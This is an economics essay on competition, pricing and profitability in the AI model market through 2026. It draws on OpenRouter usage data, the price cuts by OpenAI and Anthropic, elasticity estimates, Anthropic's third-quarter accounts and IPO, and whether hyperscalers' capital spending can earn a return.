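*Contra Acemoglu on AI* reports his illustration that harmful tasks could raise GDP by 2% but lower welfare by 0.72%. The calculation draws on an experiment with students who used TikTok or Instagram. On average, they wanted about $53 to leave the platform for a month while others stayed, but would have paid about $19 for everyone to leave. Acemoglu treats the $53 as revenue and the $19 as harm, which gives

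2% × 19/53 = 0.72%.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu offers no evidence that AI's harms will resemble those of social media, or that harmful new tasks will outweigh beneficial ones. The economist Tyler Cowen argues similarly in a blog post on Acemoglu's paper that people make pictures and songs with AI because they enjoy it, not because their friends do. That seems right about pictures and songs, but the experiment with American parents found that schoolwork can trap people into using AI because others do. Many parents who would pay for their own child's AI subscription would prefer that no student had AI. Acemoglu's 0.72% is best read as an illustration of how GDP and welfare can diverge, and he leaves it out of his main productivity estimate.

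People mostly ask chatbots for information, advice and help with writing, and few of these uses appear to be contests. Someone who learns how to fix a tap takes nothing from anyone else. The topic of a conversation doesn't always show whether it involves a contest, because help with writing includes cover letters and advice includes exam coaching. Still, contests would have to make up a very large part of AI use to cancel most of its benefits. If a fifth of the $172 billion in benefits that American users report came from contests and cancelled out completely, about $138 billion would remain.

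## Competition among providers for the same capabilities

Many AI models have become close substitutes, but demand is growing fast, and rivals usually take months to match a new capability. These last two facts weaken the sceptical argument that providers are competing for a fixed prize, like applicants who spend money on AI to win the same job. That argument assumes that customers see the models as interchangeable, total demand stays the same, and every provider reaches the same capabilities.

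### Do new models take rivals' customers?

Many businesses buy AI through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to a model. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one API and switch between them easily. OpenRouter publishes usage figures, so economists can see which models lose business when a new one appears.

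*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used these figures to study three releases and found that some mainly replaced existing models while others mainly attracted new use. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) added more releases. The table shows where each model's use seemed to come from in the 20 days after its launch.

| New model | Developer | Apparent source of its use |
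|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | New use |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Unclear, but two rival models stopped growing |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | xAI | New use |

Anthropic's new models mostly took customers from its own older ones. Claude 3.5 lost almost as much use as Claude 3.7 gained, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. If customers had seen all these models as interchangeable, a better Claude would have taken use from the others too. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap when it came out, though not among the most capable models, and total use on the platform grew as use of Flash grew.

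Because these comparisons are not experiments, a large app that happened to join OpenRouter in the week of a launch would look like market expansion. Use that is new to OpenRouter may also have moved from elsewhere, for example if a company that used to buy directly from OpenAI switched to OpenRouter. xAI subsidised Grok Code Fast 1, and a popular coding app offered it for free, so some of the extra use may have been worth little. 20 days is also too short to capture customers who take months to switch.

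Differences between models give providers some protection from competition. On OpenRouter, no single model led in every type of work. Demirer and colleagues scored models on an index that combines eight tests of ability. The best model in December 2025 scored just over 0.7. The models people used had an average score of 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation. About 90% of tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less, so a provider can attract many customers without having the best model.

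Customers can switch more easily if they already use more than one model, which is called multi-homing. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper, found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms still did over 90% of their work with one model, which suggests that they were only trying out the others. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so some of the firms were using two models from the same developer. The journal version, published in 2026 under the same title by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only OpenRouter data, and its abstract doesn't mention multi-homing.

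Customers switch models quickly when a better one appears. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of all use that month. The same ten had about 30% in September, and none of them was yet on the market in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place at some point in the year.

### The price war of 2026

By mid-2026, the leading models were similar enough that providers kept responding to each other's price cuts. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the changes. The table gives prices per million tokens for input, output and cached text (text the model has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation).

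| Model and its successor | Launch price in June or July | Price at the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, then GPT-6 Luna | $1 / $6 / $0.10 | $0.10 / $0.50 / $0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6.1 Sol | $5 / $30 / $0.50 | $2 / $10 / $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5, then Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25 / $0.50 | $4 / $20 / $0.20 |
| Claude Fable 5, then Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 / $1 | $10 / $50 / $0.25 |

Fable is less of an exception than it looks. Coding agents mostly reread cached text, and Woolf estimates that the lower cache price alone made Fable 70–75% cheaper for such work.

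The largest single cut came on 30 July, when OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 had helped make its own systems more efficient and that it was passing the savings on to customers (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*). Competition probably played a part too. Woolf points out that at its old price, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost. On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other, and both again credited efficiency (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*).

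The effect of a price cut on total surplus depends on whether it comes from lower costs or lower margins. If a million tokens become 80 cents cheaper to produce and the price falls by 80 cents, society saves 80 cents' worth of computing. If costs haven't changed, the same cut moves 80 cents from the provider to the customer, and creates value only if it leads to more use. The journal article, in a passage quoted in the German newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, gives both kinds of reason for falling prices: better-designed models need fewer parameters for the same ability, hardware and the software that runs the models have improved, and providers are competing harder. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributed to the cuts in 2026.

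Some customers switched providers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI价格战升温* (2026), summarises a Wall Street Journal report on two of them. Retool, which sells a platform for building software, now mainly uses OpenAI's models. Its chief executive estimates that they cost about 20% less than Anthropic's. Retool also switched because Anthropic had decided to keep Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, while nearly all of Retool's contracts promise to delete customers' data. Reevo, a start-up that makes sales software, moved towards OpenAI to save money and to depend less on any one developer. Its chief executive said this preference might change again.

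OpenRouter's figures on about 120,000 businesses show the same shift. At the start of 2026, Anthropic received three quarters of what these businesses spent on Anthropic and OpenAI models, but by September its share was about half. Among 70,000 customers of the financial company Ramp, spending on OpenAI overtook spending on Anthropic in mid-September, but Anthropic was narrowly ahead again by the end of the week. Both samples lean towards technology companies, which probably switch providers faster than most businesses.

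Market shares always add up to 100%, so one provider can gain share only if another loses it, but all providers can earn more revenue if total spending grows. Suppose a group of businesses spends $100 on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, $75 of it with Anthropic. If Anthropic's share falls to half, it still earns more than before once total spending passes $150. Anthropic's revenue from all sources rose 45%, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third, according to *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026). This growth came during the price war, while OpenAI was catching up with Anthropic in business spending.

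### Does demand grow when prices fall?

The price cuts of 2026 continued a much longer decline. For a model as capable as GPT-4, the best available in 2023, the lowest price on OpenRouter fell about a thousandfold in two years. *KI ist anders*, a second newsletter post quoting the journal article, notes that this was far faster than the fall in the cost of computing, data storage or genome sequencing. The figure tracks the price of the cheapest model with the same test scores, but some buyers might not accept that model as a replacement.

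Other measures show slower declines. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models (a 47% annual decline) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models (a 36% annual decline). These rates are probably slower because today's economy models are much more capable than those of a few years ago, so buyers get more for the lower price.

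Price elasticity shows how much demand responds. If it is constant at ε, then

use = A × price^(−ε),

where A is how much customers would use at a price of one. Halving the price multiplies use by 2^ε and revenue by 2^ε / 2.

| Price elasticity | Change in use when the price halves | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1.0 | +100% | 0% |
| 1.1 | +114% | +7% |

In a working paper, Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price elasticity of demand is about 1.1. They look at open-weight models that several companies sell access to. When one company changes its price and the others don't, the model's quality stays the same, so any change in sales probably comes from the price. Comparing expensive models with cheap ones would not isolate the effect of price, because better models tend to have both higher prices and more users.

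This method overstates how much the whole market responds to price. A company that cuts its price takes customers from others selling the same model, and this business stealing adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter also automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the whole market's elasticity is well below their estimate. If so, a price cut on an unchanged model reduces the industry's revenue in the short run. The response may be larger over several years, because firms need time to find uses for AI and build software around it.

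Revenue can still grow fast because models improve. Suppose a company spends $100 a month on a model that drafts its emails. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1.1, the company will spend about $107. But if a better model at the old price can also test software and check contracts, the company might spend $300. In the formula, a better model raises A, while a lower price moves customers along the same demand curve.

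Buyers seem to use falling prices to get better models. On OpenRouter, the average price of input tokens stayed close to $1 per million throughout 2025, while the median score of the models people used rose from 0.30 to 0.44. In 2026 the average cost per token also fell, to 43.3% of its April level, according to data Woolf cites from Vercel, a company that also gives developers access to many models. Customers' total spending still rose, so they must have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens as in April (1 / 0.433).

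Broader figures also point to a growing market. American firms expected to spend $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026). The analyst Azeem Azhar estimates in an interview, *Full Transcript*, that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026.

This growth shows that AI providers are not dividing a fixed sum among themselves, but it doesn't measure how much value they create. When a firm uses AI instead of a freelance writer, the providers' market grows and the writer loses income.

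### How long a technical lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each remained the most capable model for about a year. From spring 2024 the lead changed more often, and open-weight models were close behind.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, measured how long open-weight models took to match the best closed model on a test of graduate-level science. The average delay was 27 weeks in the first half of 2024, 17 weeks in the second half and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. Nagle and Yue attribute the shorter delay to heavier investment by Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and to Meta's continued releases.

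Another possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models, but the accusation doesn't show how much distillation contributed to the catch-up.

Trailing providers eventually match most of the capabilities that tests measure, but by then the leaders have usually added new ones. Once several companies can offer a capability, its price falls and people use it for more things, while the leaders charge more for whatever the others can't yet do.

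Open-weight models cut prices the most because many companies can compete to sell the same model. In 2025 OpenRouter users could buy DeepSeek-V3 from 16 companies but GPT-5 only from OpenAI and Microsoft. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87–90% less than closed ones with the same test scores.

Yet most buyers preferred closed models. The working paper's introduction puts open-weight models' share of tokens at "consistently below 30%", but its more detailed figures show that the share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December.

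Open-weight models can hold down prices even for people who never use them. TSE's *How should AI be priced?* (2026) describes a theoretical model by Alex Smolin and colleagues in which customers who value AI little switch to a cheap open-weight model, while those who value it highly stay with the premium one. The premium provider's best response is to cut prices for the customers in between. OpenAI's price cut for Luna, its smallest model, roughly fits this pattern. Patience likewise argues that open-weight models don't need a large market share to set the price.

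### The savings that buyers forgo

If open-weight models are so much cheaper, buyers who stay with closed ones may be wasting money. Nagle and Yue tried to calculate how much. For each closed model on OpenRouter and each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open-weight model that cost less and scored higher on a test. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00, but people used GPT-4.1 far more.

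They then calculated what buyers would have saved by switching whenever such an alternative existed. The answer was between 57% and 80% of everything spent on OpenRouter, depending on the test and on how they chose among the alternatives. They applied the median to an estimate of worldwide spending on model APIs in 2025:

70.6% × $35.1 billion = $24.8 billion.

Their other estimates range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. All of them assume that the rest of the market resembles OpenRouter, which handled less than 1% of it.

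Buyers may have good reasons to pay more. Tests can miss qualities such as reliability, and a company that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model would have to redo that work for another. A large provider also gives the buyer someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. Other reasons are mistaken, as with the organisations Nagle and Yue met that worried about foreign agents intercepting their questions to a Chinese model, even if it ran on their own computers. The study can't separate the good reasons from the mistaken ones, so its $24.8 billion estimate covers both and is not a measure of waste.

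Most of the savings would also be a transfer. Suppose a closed model sells for $1 and costs 30 cents to run, while an equally good open-weight model sells for 30 cents and costs 25 cents to run. A buyer who switches saves 70 cents, but society saves only 5 cents' worth of computing. The other 65 cents come out of providers' margins. The gain to society would be larger if the lower price led the buyer to use AI more.

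Nagle and Yue also asked what would happen if open-weight models disappeared and their users had to buy the cheapest closed model of at least the same quality. These users would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year, because some closed models were already cheap. But this calculation holds closed models' prices constant. If open-weight models keep those prices low, they are worth much more to buyers. The price cuts of 2026 may have given many buyers part of the $24.8 billion without switching.

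### The cost of training similar models

When providers compete, several companies pay to train models that can do much the same things, and prices don't reflect this duplicated cost. In the invented market with Ruth and Omar, a second provider that spent $8 on an identical model would waste the money if the price stayed at $10. But if the first provider had been charging $20, which only Ruth was willing to pay, and competition lowered the price to $10, Omar would start using the chatbot and add $10 of value. After subtracting the second provider's $8 training cost, society would be $2 better off.

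The same reasoning applies to a larger market. Suppose customers spend $100 a year on a model at $1 per unit, and each unit costs 25 cents to run. A rival then trains a similar model, and the price falls to 50 cents.

| Yearly effect before training costs | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' gain | +$59 | +$72 |
| Providers' combined loss | −$40 | −$21 |
| Change in total surplus | +$19 | +$50 |

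In both cases, users save $50 on what they already used, which is a transfer from the original provider. The increase in total surplus comes entirely from extra use. The rival's model is worth training only if it costs society less than $19 to $50 a year per $100 of original customer spending. A third company that pushes the price down to the running cost of 25 cents adds another $6 to $23 to total surplus. A fourth company with the same model adds only its training costs.

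In December 2025 OpenRouter offered models from ten closed developers and 75 open-weight ones. If ten companies each spent $1 billion a year on training similar models, the nine extra models would cost $9 billion, or about 8% of Azhar's $110 billion estimate of customer spending. At $5 billion each, the extra cost would be $45 billion, or 41%. The benefits of competition could easily justify the smaller amount, but might not justify the larger one. The companies don't disclose enough to show which amount is closer to the real one, or how much of their research repeats what a competitor has already done.

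Some of this duplication is useful in other ways. In spring 2026, demand for Anthropic's coding tool was so strong that the service often broke down, but customers who could use another provider's model could keep working. When companies try different methods, they are also more likely to find a better one, and one company's discovery often spreads to the rest. But rivalry can push companies to release models faster than they think wise. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower development of the most advanced models shortly before their companies released models on the same day in September, although those models were not a major step forward in capability.

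Published models and distillation reduce duplication because followers can build on work that others have already paid for. But they also shorten the time the leader has to charge for a new capability, so a company that expects rivals to copy its model within three months has less reason to spend billions training it.

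## Profit margins and investment returns when models are interchangeable

A provider that expects rivals to match its model within months will train it only if it can earn the money back in that time. The last premise of the sceptical argument is that it can't, because sellers of interchangeable goods earn no margin. This is roughly true of a model that rivals have already matched, but less clearly true of companies that keep making new models, whose accounts for 2026 give mixed evidence.

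### Why matched models sell at cost

Suppose two providers sell identical models, and each spends $1 on computing to answer a thousand questions. If both charge $3, either one can win all of the other's customers by charging $2.99. The other then has a reason to charge $2.98, and the price keeps falling until it is close to $1. That price covers the computing but leaves almost nothing to repay the cost of training. The providers still cut prices because they have already spent the training money and can't get it back by refusing a sale.

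This result requires buyers who see no difference between the models and can switch for free, and providers with enough computers to serve everybody. It also requires equal running costs. If one provider spends 60 cents where its rival spends $1, it can charge 99 cents, take the whole market and keep a margin of 39 cents.

Providers still train models because they expect to be ahead for a while. Suppose training costs $2 billion. After inference costs, the model earns $400 million a month while it is ahead and $50 million a month once a rival has matched it, and the provider sells it for 12 months. With a lead of L months, the provider's profit in millions of dollars is

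400L + 50(12 − L) − 2,000 = 350L − 1,400.

| Lead | Earned while ahead | Earned afterwards | Profit after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $800 million | $500 million | −$700 million |
| 3 months | $1,200 million | $450 million | −$350 million |
| 4 months | $1,600 million | $400 million | $0 |
| 6 months | $2,400 million | $300 million | +$700 million |

The four-month break-even depends on the invented figures. If the number of customers doubles and training costs stay the same, the provider needs a lead of only about five weeks to break even. If training costs also double, it needs a four-month lead again. Profit therefore depends on how quickly rivals catch up and on whether the market grows faster than the cost of training.

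When a rival catches up, most of the $350 million a month goes to customers through lower prices, which also lead to extra use. A three-month lead is bad for the provider but good for its customers, though only if the provider expected a longer one; otherwise it wouldn't have trained the model.

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, made a similar calculation for a real model, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and replaced with GPT-5.2 four months later. Using press reports, they estimate that in those months OpenAI took in about $6 billion from all its products and spent about $4 billion on inference, which left about $500 million a month. OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. It would have needed ten months to earn that back, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5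 within three. The comparison is rough because some of the research will also help later models and OpenAI began some of the work on GPT-5 more than four months before its release.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that annual accounts make this kind of business look worse than it is. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* reports the example of a company that trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. The company also spends $1 billion in 2024 to train the next model, so its accounts show a loss of $800 million that year even though the first model returned twice its cost. The accounting point is fair, but the example assumes that each model earns more than it cost. Sceptics doubt that assumption, and it probably didn't hold for GPT-5.

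### What could protect a margin

Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, accepts that any single model soon becomes a commodity but argues that a provider can stay profitable by always having a newer one. Anthropic and OpenAI release a leading model every eight weeks at the median, and open-weight developers take about four months to catch up. As evidence, Nicolas cites the growing premium that buyers pay for closed models on OpenRouter.

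| | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of closed models, per million tokens | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Average price of open-weight models | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Closed price ÷ open-weight price | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Open-weight models' share of paid tokens | 32% | 70% |

The premium shows that buyers don't see all models as interchangeable. But the ratio doesn't show whether training pays, because providers repay training costs in dollars. The gap between the two prices fell from 93 cents to 44 cents per million tokens. The table also implies that closed models' share of spending fell from about 90% to 72%. The ratio may have risen partly because buyers moved easy tasks to open-weight models and kept using closed models for difficult ones.

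Staying ahead is also expensive. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core plan as using its models to build better ones, and notes the company's warning that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this.

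Scarce computing capacity can keep prices above cost even when models are identical. If customers want 100 units when the price equals cost and providers have computers for only 70, no provider gains by undercutting, since a full provider can't serve the customers it would win. The price rises until customers want only 70 units. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that even record spending wasn't buying enough computing capacity to meet demand. But the extra income goes to whoever owns the computers. A provider that rents them keeps it only if it signed its contracts before rents rose, and one that signs long contracts during a shortage may still be paying high rents after the shortage ends.

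Switching costs work differently, because they protect a margin without making the product better. If moving to another model would take $10,000 of programmers' time, a company's current provider can charge up to $10,000 more than a rival before the company leaves. Providers therefore offer discounts to win customers, which uses up part of the later profit. Lock-in also seems weak so far. In the first nine months of 2026, usage-based charges made up 79% of Anthropic's sales, and *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes the company's warning that much of its revenue isn't covered by long-term contracts. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that models which keep learning from a customer's work could strengthen lock-in, since a new model would have to start from nothing.

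Distribution may be a stronger protection. A company that runs a search engine or an office suite can put its model in front of people who would never compare models. OpenAI has begun showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users, and Sevilla and colleagues think this could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any new users. If models are interchangeable, a customer base becomes more valuable, because the company that has it can buy from the cheapest model supplier.

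The same applies to products built on models. Nicolas compares AI models with email and text messaging, open standards that nobody can charge for but that support very profitable companies. A tool for coding or legal research can likewise earn a margin from its design or reputation, even if any of ten models could power it. This is a good reason to think that somebody will profit from AI, but it is less reassuring for investors in a company that mainly sells tokens.

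### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026, before it sold shares to the public. The table combines figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
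|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $5.56 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Other operating costs | $5.02 billion | $7.66 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | +$974 million | −$567 million |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blames the loss mainly on two items. One is $5.0 billion of computing that it rented under short-term contracts. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, explains that the company normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand was higher than expected, so it had to pay a premium for more at short notice. The $5.0 billion includes both the normal price of this computing and the premium. If computing costs had stayed at the same share of revenue as in the second quarter, they would have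 been $8.2 billion in the third quarter instead of $9.9 billion, so the premium may have been around $1.7 billion.

The other item is a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Anthropic paid no cash for it and would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion without it. The charge is a real cost to shareholders, but it is not evidence of whether selling AI is profitable. In terms of total surplus, it is a transfer to charities. The adjusted margin in the table excludes both this charge and employees' share-based pay.

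Price competition played a smaller part. Anthropic estimates that price reductions and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. With that revenue, the ratio would have been 1.78, so lower prices explain about a sixth of its fall. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the sceptical argument, in which price cuts eliminate the margin. The bigger problem in the third quarter was that computing capacity was scarce and Anthropic didn't own enough of it.

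Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of which came from an accounting charge rather than from its operations. Some investors held notes that they could exchange for Anthropic shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as an expense.

### Why the compute ratio is not a gross margin

A ratio of 1.72 means that computing took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, which might suggest a gross margin of 42%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sells:

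gross margin = (revenue − cost of revenue) / revenue.

Only some of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers. The rest goes to training, research, free users and the company's own staff. Nicolas cites accounts for January to September 2026 that show revenue of $33.2 billion and a cost of revenue of $4.8 billion, which gives a gross margin of about 85%. Computing in the second and third quarters alone cost $15.4 billion, more than three times the cost of revenue for all nine months. Nicolas also cites an analyst who calculates a margin of about 65% by adding to costs the computing for free users and the fees Anthropic pays to cloud companies that resell its models.

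Even a 65% gross margin is hard to reconcile with the claim that models sell at cost. The sceptic's best reply is that a provider can earn a high gross margin only while its model is ahead, and that it spends the resulting profit on staying ahead. In the lead-time example, the provider has a high margin for the first three months and still loses $350 million. Operating profit is the better measure here because it accounts for the cost of developing the next model. By that measure, Anthropic was close to breaking even in both quarters while its revenue grew extremely fast.

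### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to about $10 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to documents seen by the Wall Street Journal and described in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Investors therefore paid for about half of its adjusted third-quarter costs.

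| Change from second to third quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +$5.4 billion | +$3.3 billion |
| Adjusted costs | +$5.1 billion | +$4.1 billion |
| Adjusted costs per extra dollar of revenue | $0.95 | $1.24 |

The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This difference affects revenue more than profit. The two companies may also define their adjusted figures differently.

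Free users probably account for a large part of the gap. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that serving them took 40–50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. Like the free chatbot in Ruth's case, this service gives people something they value at the expense of the provider's investors. OpenAI hopes to earn the money back later through advertising or subscriptions. If it never does, its investors will bear the large cost of the public's free use.

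One company is near break-even, and another is losing more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue. These two cases don't establish whether model companies will earn a return, but they show that similar technology can produce very different financial results, depending on who the customers are and how much a company spends on growth.

### Chipmakers and cloud companies

The AI providers' biggest cost is revenue for their suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and that close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft. SpaceX, which also rents out computers, received $5.03 billion from a single customer in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. The amount is almost the same as Anthropic's bill for short-term computing, although neither company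 has confirmed a link.

Chipmakers have earned the clearest profits. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia made a net profit of about $73 billion on revenue of $130 billion. Advisor Perspectives (2026) notes that the data-centre boom has increased chipmakers' free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending), while the large cloud companies' free cash flow has turned negative.

Resellers that add little earn much less. In 2025 OpenRouter passed on the model companies' prices without a markup and charged customers a fee of about 5%. A reseller with distribution can ask for more. Microsoft takes a share of OpenAI's revenue that Sevilla and colleagues estimate at around 20%.

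Producer surplus therefore has to include the whole supply chain. Suppose a provider pays a cloud company $50 for computing and loses $10 on the service it sells. If the cloud company and its suppliers spent $30 on labour, power and materials, they gain $20, and producers as a group are $10 better off. A loss at OpenAI may be partly a transfer to the shareholders of Microsoft and Nvidia.

### Anthropic's commitments and its listing

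Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months to September 2027 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with most of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay even for computers it doesn't use.

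At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, and the next 12 months' payments would take all of it. The payments to the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by 55% just to match that figure, which would leave nothing for salaries or other costs. Growth on that scale is plausible, since revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. The risk is that most customers can leave at short notice, while Anthropic is often locked into its computing deals. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of the value of its seven largest computing deals.

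The total also overstates how firm the commitments are, because about $213.8 billion of it can be cancelled or depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If it still runs out of money, others will bear some of the losses. Broadcom, for example, has agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

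None of this deterred investors. Two days before the listing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the shares sold for $83 and opened at $111.50 on 19 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most in history. At the opening price, the company was worth about $2 trillion, and people who had bought at $83 had gained about $28 billion. That gain was mostly a transfer from the earlier owners, who could have raised the same money by selling fewer shares.

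Without any growth, Anthropic would need $200 billion of profit every year for shareholders to earn 10% a year on $2 trillion. Its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was $2.5 billion, or about $10 billion a year. The share price therefore reflects investors' expectation that Anthropic will capture much more value in future, and is not evidence that it has created that much value or will do so.

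### What $740 billion has to earn

Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital in the first half of 2026, because it rents most of its computers. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which build data centres, together expect to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Some of that money pays for computers that Anthropic has promised to rent, so these figures shouldn't be added to Anthropic's commitments.

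The research group Epoch AI estimates that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle is growing by about 70% a year, and the cash from their operations by about 23%, The Decoder reports. Amazon's free cash flow fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year (The Next Web, 2026). Companies increasingly borrow, sell shares or lease equipment to cover the gap between their spending and the cash they generate. A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is in use. All five companies are still profitable.

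To repay an investment K over n years with a return of r, a company needs a yearly cash flow of

K × r / [1 − (1 + r)^(−n)].

For $740 billion over five years at 10%, this is

$740 billion × 0.1 / (1 − 1.1^(−5)) = about $195 billion a year.

This has to be extra operating cash flow, which is the cash left after electricity, wages and other running costs but before new investment. Azhar estimates that customers spend $110 billion a year, well short of the required amount even before subtracting running costs.

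The hurdle depends heavily on how long the equipment stays useful. It rises to $298 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $139 billion if it lasts eight. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at about 60% of the cost of owning a large data centre. If 60% of the money pays for equipment that lasts five years and the rest for buildings and power connections that last 15, the companies need about $156 billion a year.

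The new AI income needed is lower if we exclude spending that has little to do with generative AI, since some of the $740 billion goes to things like Amazon's warehouses. It is also lower if we count spending that protects the companies' existing businesses. If Google would have lost $20 billion a year of search income without AI, keeping that income is a return on the investment even though its cash flow doesn't rise. However, the calculation ignores taxes, which would raise the income needed, and assumes that the cash starts to arrive within a year. A two-year delay would raise the income needed by 21%, to about $236 billion.

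It also covers only one year's spending. If the four companies invested $740 billion every year, they would need another $195 billion in yearly cash flow for each year's investment, or almost $1 trillion by the fifth year. Part of cloud companies' current income comes from AI providers that are spending their investors' money. Those payments will continue only if the providers eventually earn enough from their own customers.

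Investors are divided about this. Fears about the companies' spending helped cut the value of the Nasdaq 100 share index by about $1 trillion at the end of October, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Less than three weeks later, investors paid record sums for shares in Anthropic.

### Investors can lose while society gains

Innovators have usually kept only a small part of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the gains from new technology in the American nonfarm economy between 1948 and 2001. Almost all of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

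Nordhaus reached this figure by comparing productivity, prices and profits. He estimated that innovators capture about 7% of the gains at first, and judged that this share then shrinks by about 20% a year as others copy them. If the gains to society last indefinitely and we discount future money at 9% a year, a simple formula gives almost the same answer:

7% × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20) = 2.2%.

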